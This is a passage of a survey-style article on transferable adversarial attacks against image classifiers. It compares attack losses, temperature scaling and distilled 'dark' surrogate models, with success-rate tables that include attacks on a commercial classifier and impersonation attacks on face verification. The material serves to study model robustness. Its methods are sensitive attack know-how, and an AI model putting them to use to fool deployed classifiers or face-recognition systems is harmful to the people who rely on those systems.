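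Softer outputs help most when the target class is a poor match for the image. Weng and colleagues tested target classes of different ranks in the surrogate's predictions for the clean image, again transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| Attack loss | 2nd-ranked class | 200th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 77.4% | 26.9% | 7.0% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 89.0% | 81.0% | 62.5% |
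| Logit loss | 83.7% | 74.5% | 52.4% |
| Margin calibration | 87.4% | 61.3% | 23.0% |

T = 10 raised the success rate by less than 12 points with the second-ranked class, but ninefold with the lowest-ranked class. Margin calibration, which did well in the previous test, fell far behind on low-ranked classes.

Temperature scaling also helps when the attacker trains a separate network to generate perturbations. Training that network using cross-entropy with a temperature of T = 5, instead of ordinary cross-entropy, raised the targeted success rate on a VGG-19 from 70.44% to 86.65%.

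Two results are less encouraging. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, every loss in the comparison had a success rate below 4% on all three target models. On Google's commercial image classifier, with perturbations from four surrogates combined, the logit loss produced the chosen label on 16 of 100 images, T = 5 on 15 and margin calibration on 12. The sample is too small to rank the logit loss against T = 5, but it shows no sign of a large benefit from calibration over the logit loss.

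These experiments used pretrained networks and didn't vary label smoothing, so they don't show whether the logit loss would restore targeted transfer from smoothed surrogates. The logit loss would remove any problem with the class weights, but if the drop in targeted transfer comes from the Jacobian, most of it should remain.

### Smaller gains against stronger baselines

The best temperature differs between surrogates, and an attacker without access to the target can't easily tune it. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* therefore sets the scale separately for each image. It divides the logits by

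(z_max − μ) / (2σ),

where z_max is the highest logit, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits. The table gives average targeted success over sixteen target models, one of which is the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Logit loss | T = 5 | Margin calibration | Normalized calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| ResNet-50, slight adversarial training | 55.7% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
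| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

Normalized calibration beats the logit loss by at most five points and the fixed temperature by less than two. Changing the surrogate has a much larger effect. With the logit loss, switching from the standard ResNet-50 to the slightly adversarially trained one adds 21 points, consistent with the earlier evidence that small training perturbations improve a surrogate.

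Normalized calibration doesn't always help either. In attacks that average gradients over darker copies of the image, it lowered success rates for all four surrogates, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The paper suggests this is because scaling the pixels interferes with the size of the network's features.

Some later work has kept the logit loss and tried to improve other parts of the attack. In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that perturbations depend heavily on a few of the surrogate's parameters. When they removed the 0.5% of parameters that mattered most to each perturbation, seven earlier attacks' success rates on the surrogate itself fell from about 98% to between 16% and 51%. Their attack randomly removes a small share of parameters each time it computes a gradient, so the perturbation can't rely on the same ones throughout.

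From a ResNet-50 surrogate, this raised average targeted success on six transformer-based models to 45.0%, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier attack. No choice of loss had reached 4% from an Inception-v3 surrogate, but Su and colleagues report 53.5% success against ResNet-50 and 68.4% against DenseNet-121. The comparison isn't like for like, because they used up to 1,000 iterations with five gradients per iteration. Even so, it suggests that transfer from Inception-v3 was poor largely because the perturbations were too specific to the surrogate, which a different temperature doesn't fix.

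### Calibration error as a predictor of transfer

If overconfident surrogates need softer outputs in targeted attacks, a surrogate's calibration error might predict how well its attacks transfer, but direct measurements are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues compared transfer success with accuracy, white-box success, smoothness and gradient similarity, but not with calibration error. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that gradient similarity and loss curvature are highly significant predictors, neither of which measures calibration.

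Temperature scaling gives strong reason to doubt that calibration error determines transfer success. Dividing all the logits by a temperature T can correct a surrogate's calibration without changing its predicted labels, and it only rescales the Jacobian of the logits by 1/T. With the logit loss or a margin loss, PGD would therefore compute the same perturbations before and after scaling, and they would transfer equally well.

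With cross-entropy, temperature scaling shifts the class weights, but the temperature needed for calibration is usually modest. Müller and colleagues used 1.9 for one network. In the two-pixel example, that temperature lowers the weight of "dog" from 99% to 92%, and the gradient keeps its sign at both pixels. Real images have many pixels where the classes' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, and the sign would flip at some of them.

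The temperature that calibrates a surrogate is also unlikely to be the best one for a targeted attack. Weng and colleagues got their best results from ResNet-50 at T = 5 to 10. If that network needed only a mild correction to be calibrated, as the one studied by Müller and colleagues did, the temperatures that worked best for the attack would make it badly underconfident.

Surrogates with similar calibration can also have very different Jacobians. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, mild label smoothing (α = 0.05) improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling did. But smoothing requires retraining the network, and Zhang and colleagues found that a smoothing strength of about 0.1 greatly reduced transfer. An attacker who compared only the two calibration errors could not tell these surrogates apart.

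Calibration error might still correlate with transfer in some collections of models. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* found that attacks from networks stopped early in training transferred significantly better than attacks from fully trained ones. Early stopping probably also limits overconfidence, because ordinary training keeps widening the logit gap. Among such networks, better calibration could therefore accompany better transfer. Adding label-smoothed networks, which are well calibrated but transfer badly, would weaken or reverse the correlation.

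Changing the temperature also changes the overall spread of a model's logits without moving its decision boundaries. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* observes that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have similarly spread logits and that attacks may transfer better between them, and it suggests that such models share more of their decision boundaries. They may, but the similar spread can't be the cause of the shared boundaries.

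The scale of the surrogates' outputs matters when an attacker adds the losses of several surrogates, and giving each surrogate its own temperature could balance those losses. When Weng and colleagues combined three surrogates to attack a fourth model, a shared temperature of 5 improved on both ordinary cross-entropy and the logit loss. They didn't try a different fixed temperature for each surrogate.

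## Soft labels and other cases where softer outputs help

Uniform label smoothing nearly always made surrogates worse, and a higher temperature helped mainly in the loss of a targeted attack. The strongest evidence that softer training labels can improve a surrogate comes from training on labels produced by another network.

In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu train a "dark surrogate model". "Dark knowledge" commonly means the information in a network's probabilities for the wrong classes, such as how much a handwritten 2 looks like a 7.

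### Training a dark surrogate

The attacker starts with a teacher, which is an ordinary pretrained classifier for the same task. By default it has the same architecture as the surrogate. The attacker gives a new network random starting weights and then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and mix them. The default is cutmix, which pastes a random rectangle from one image into another.
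2. Run each mixed image through the teacher and use the teacher's softmax probabilities as the label. The original labels play no part.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the new network's probabilities for the same mixed image.
4. Update the new network's weights to lower this loss, leaving the teacher unchanged.

After training, the attacker puts the teacher aside and runs a normal transfer attack on the new network.

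The mixing step is there because a teacher is often almost certain about its own training images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 teacher's probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that they barely differed from ordinary labels. CutMix made the teacher clearly less confident on about 40% of the images.

### Untargeted attacks

Yang, Xiao and Yu tested three architectures. The first table shows success rates for a one-step gradient-sign attack at 16/255 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each teacher has the same architecture as its surrogate.

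| Surrogate and target | Ordinary labels | Teacher labels, no mixing | Teacher labels, cutmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 | 73.0% | 74.1% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 70.0% | 68.2% | 87.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18 | 45.2% | 46.2% | 72.2% |
| DenseNet-121 to MobileNetV2 | 65.1% | 65.5% | 88.4% |
| MobileNetV2 to ResNet-18 | 38.2% | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| MobileNetV2 to DenseNet-121 | 60.6% | 59.7% | 85.7% |

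The full method raised the success rate by 18 to 27 percentage points. Without mixing, the teacher's labels changed it by −1.8 to +3.1 points, which is close to a null result for a sample of this size.

On ImageNet, the attacks targeted nine public models, three standard and six defended. The next table shows the average success rates across all nine for the paper's strongest attack, which combines momentum with several transformations of the image and gradient. All the dark surrogates used cutmix.

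| Surrogate | Ordinary labels | ResNet-18 teacher | DenseNet-121 teacher | MobileNetV2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 78.3% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 50.9% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 60.8% |

Every combination of teacher and surrogate beat the ordinary surrogate. A teacher with a different architecture may help partly because the surrogate learns from a second kind of network, which is similar to attacking several models at once. That can't explain the gains of 10 to 20 points with a teacher of the same architecture. DenseNet-121 was the worst teacher for all three surrogates, and the paper doesn't establish what makes a good teacher.

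### Separating the labels from the mixing

Ordinary cutmix also changes the labels. If a rectangle pasted from a truck image covers 30% of a cat image, the standard label is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". Yang, Xiao and Yu also trained ResNet-18 surrogates with these labels, which shows what mixing does without a teacher. The averages are again over the nine ImageNet targets.

| Training of the ResNet-18 surrogate | Untargeted success |
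|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4% |
| Cutout, standard labels | 58.4% |
| Mixup, standard labels | 53.5% |
| Cutmix, standard labels | 52.0% |
| Cutmix, teacher labels | 78.3% |

The last two surrogates were trained on images mixed in the same way and differed only in their labels. Switching to the teacher's labels added 26 points, so the mixing alone can't account for the gain.

Without mixing, the teacher's labels had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 but helped on ImageNet, where mixing added to the gain. The paper attributes this difference to the difficulty of ImageNet, where a teacher is less certain and its labels are further from ordinary ones even before mixing.

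Another ImageNet experiment blended the teacher's label with the ordinary one, without mixing the images. Transfer improved as the teacher's label got more weight and was best when the ordinary label got none.

The rows with standard labels also support Zhang and colleagues' finding that mixup and cutmix make surrogates worse, though the damage was much smaller here. Cutmix lowered success by 8 points, whereas on ImageNette the strongest cutmix setting reduced untargeted success against DenseNet-121 from 81.4% to 18.3% at the same budget. The two experiments differ in the attack, the number of classes and the training, so it's hard to say why the drops were so unequal.

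The dark surrogate's improvement doesn't seem to come from lower confidence. A standard cutmix label gives the larger class a value spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.75. On CIFAR-10, the teacher still assigned nearly all the probability to one class for roughly 60% of the mixed images, so its labels were probably more confident on average than the standard ones. Yet cutmix improves a CIFAR-10 surrogate when used with teacher labels and makes it worse with standard labels.

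The paper includes no surrogate trained with uniform label smoothing, so the contrast between uniform and teacher-made labels comes from separate experiments with different attacks and training recipes.

### What a teacher's label can add

Suppose a classifier has four classes, and the training set contains one cat that looks a bit like a dog and another that looks a bit like a fox. The teacher's probabilities below are invented for illustration.

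| Class | Uniform smoothing (α = 0.2), either cat | Teacher, dog-like cat | Teacher, fox-like cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

All of these labels give "cat" the same confidence. But to match the teacher, the surrogate's "dog" logit has to be 0.8 above its "fox" logit for the first cat and 0.8 below it for the second. The surrogate can only do this if its logits respond to whatever makes one cat look like a dog and the other like a fox. The uniform smoothing loss is lowest when the "dog" and "fox" logits are equal on both images, so it penalizes differences between them.

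Uniform label smoothing tends to erase information about similarities between classes that an attacker could exploit, whereas a teacher model's soft labels pass that information to the surrogate. This difference could explain why the two kinds of soft label have opposite effects on transfer.

The ablations fit the explanation fairly well. The teacher's labels helped little when they were almost identical to ordinary labels, and more when the teacher was less certain. Standard mixup and cutmix labels, which are soft but cover at most two classes, made transfer worse.

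Another possible explanation for the cutmix result is that the teacher's labels help partly because they describe the mixed image more accurately, rather than because they rank the other wrong classes. For example, if the rectangle from the truck image shows only sky, the standard label still gives "truck" 0.3, while the teacher can give that class little or no weight.

A simple control could separate the effect of the teacher's confidence from the effect of the class similarities in its labels. For each unmixed ImageNet image, the control would keep the teacher's probability for the true class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. This label would be as confident as the teacher's but contain no class similarities. If the gain disappeared, the similarities would be the likely cause.

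### Do the gains hold for targeted attacks?

For its targeted experiment, the dark-surrogate paper used a different baseline, a ResNet-18 with slight adversarial training that was already a good surrogate. This model also served as the teacher, and the dark surrogate learned from its soft labels on cutmix images. With the logit loss and 200 iterations, the dark surrogate raised targeted success on Inception-v3 from 46.2% to 63.1%. Gains across the target models ranged from 6.9 to 18.1 percentage points.

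So soft labels can add to the benefit of slight adversarial training, at least when an adversarially trained teacher supplies them. But this experiment didn't compare a dark surrogate with an ordinary one, or separate the effect of the labels from that of the mixing.

Su and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with a dark one by using each in their random-pruning attack on transformer-based models.

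| Target model | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Dark ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 33.8% | 50.8% |
| LeViT | 75.4% | 84.2% |
| ConViT | 27.6% | 42.2% |
| Twins | 59.5% | 74.6% |
| PiT | 57.3% | 72.6% |
| CLIP | 15.6% | 25.1% |
| Average | 45.0% | 58.3% |

Targeted success rose on all six models. This is useful evidence because it comes from a different group and a different attack, although the dark surrogate again combines teacher labels with mixing. The attack matters at least as much as the surrogate, since the dark surrogate averaged only 20.6% without random pruning.

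Yang, Xiao and Yu also attacked face verification with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and in this case they did test the labels without mixing. A verification model decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their embeddings, the features from the layer just before the logits. A dodging attack makes the model judge two photographs of one person to be of different people. An impersonation attack makes it judge photographs of two people to be of the same person, so it resembles a targeted attack.

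| Target and attack | Ordinary labels | Teacher labels, no mixing | Teacher labels, cutmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, dodging | 79.2% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| FaceNet, impersonation | 45.4% | 53.6% | 63.0% |
| ArcFace, dodging | 77.4% | 84.2% | 90.3% |
| ArcFace, impersonation | 60.6% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Teacher labels alone improved both attacks on all four target models in the study, by 2 to 9 points, and cutmix improved them further.

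The teacher's labels must have produced the gain by changing the features that the network learned. The attack works on the embeddings, so its gradient doesn't pass through the logits or the softmax, and a better weighting of the wrong classes can't explain the gain.

### Other distilled surrogates

Several other groups have used knowledge distillation to build surrogates. Their results are mostly positive, but it's harder to tell how much the soft labels contributed.

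In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) trained a small ResNet-18 on the outputs of two larger CIFAR-10 teachers. One version switched between the teachers every four epochs, and the other learned from both at once. They then ran untargeted attacks against one model, GoogLeNet.

| Surrogate | One-step sign attack | PGD | Time for 10,000 PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher | 78% | 93% | 70 s |
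| DenseNet-161 teacher | 76% | 91% | 140 s |
| Both teachers together | 77% | 96% | 201 s |
| ResNet-18, alternating teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 s |
| ResNet-18, both teachers at once | 83% | 93% | 32 s |

The students were about as good as the two teachers together under PGD and six times faster, and they were better under the one-step attack. But the comparison doesn't include a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary labels, so the one-step gain may come from the architecture and not from distillation. The perturbations were also very large, with a root-mean-square size of about 25 brightness levels, more than a budget of 16/255 allows for any single pixel. This helps explain why every surrogate's PGD success was above 90%.

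Students did worse when their teachers' labels were softer. Raising the teachers' temperature from 1 to 5 lowered the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. If a CIFAR-10 teacher's top logit leads every other logit by 10, its probability for that class is 0.9996 at T = 1 but only 0.45 at T = 5, so the best students probably learned from labels close to ordinary one-hot labels.

This is hard to reconcile with any simple dark-knowledge explanation, because a higher temperature makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes more visible to the student. Perhaps the labels at T = 5 were too flat. Temperatures between 1 and 5 might have worked better, but the study didn't test any.

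Pradhan and colleagues also report that giving the ordinary label a weight of 0.3 helps, which would contradict the dark-surrogate result. Their tables don't show this clearly. Under PGD, adding the ordinary label raised success in two of eight comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in two. None of the changes was larger than three points.

In *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023) distil several teachers of different architectures into one student and report significantly better transfer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They started from the observation that attacks transfer less between models whose output probabilities differ more. Their attacks from a ResNet-18, for example, fooled an Inception-v3 62.87% of the time and a small vision transformer 45.99%.

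Different outputs may be more a symptom than a cause, since changing the temperature is enough to produce them. Besides using outputs, the method trains the student's input gradient to match a combination of the teachers' gradients. When two teachers' gradients conflict, it first removes the conflicting part. For instance, if they are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the first becomes (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to the second.

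PGD uses the input gradient directly, so this extra term could easily improve transfer even without the soft labels. The overall gain is therefore weak evidence for soft labels, but it suggests that an attacker can train for transferable gradients instead of relying on another regularizer to produce them.

*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement* (2024) distils a fine-tuned copy of the surrogate back into the surrogate while flattening the loss landscape, then scales the weights to imitate an ensemble of randomly pruned networks. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, this method reached an average targeted success rate of 42.2% on the transformer-based models, about twice the dark surrogate's 20.6%. The SAM results showed that flattening the loss can improve transfer with ordinary labels, so distillation may explain little of the difference.

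*Model Mimic Attack* (2024) uses the target model as the teacher. The attacker sends it images and trains a student on the probabilities it returns. The student may transfer well simply because it copies the target. The attacker also needs query access, which the strict transfer setting rules out.

### Uniform smoothing in other combinations

All of the substantial gains above come from using labels from a teacher model. Uniform smoothing has produced no comparable gain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a surrogate trained with label smoothing did worse than an ordinary one even against a VGG-16 that was also trained with label smoothing. A surrogate trained on ordinary labels with SAM and Jacobian regularization succeeded in 96.9% of untargeted attacks and 78.0% of targeted ones.

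Some untested settings and combinations could still give different results. The same study didn't try smoothing strengths below 0.1, combine SAM with label smoothing as it did with gradient penalties, or include label-smoothed models in its ensembles. Noise may be the most interesting addition to label smoothing, because in Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST experiments it greatly changed how smoothing affected the logit gradients. Those experiments measured robustness, so they don't show whether a surrogate trained with both would transfer better.
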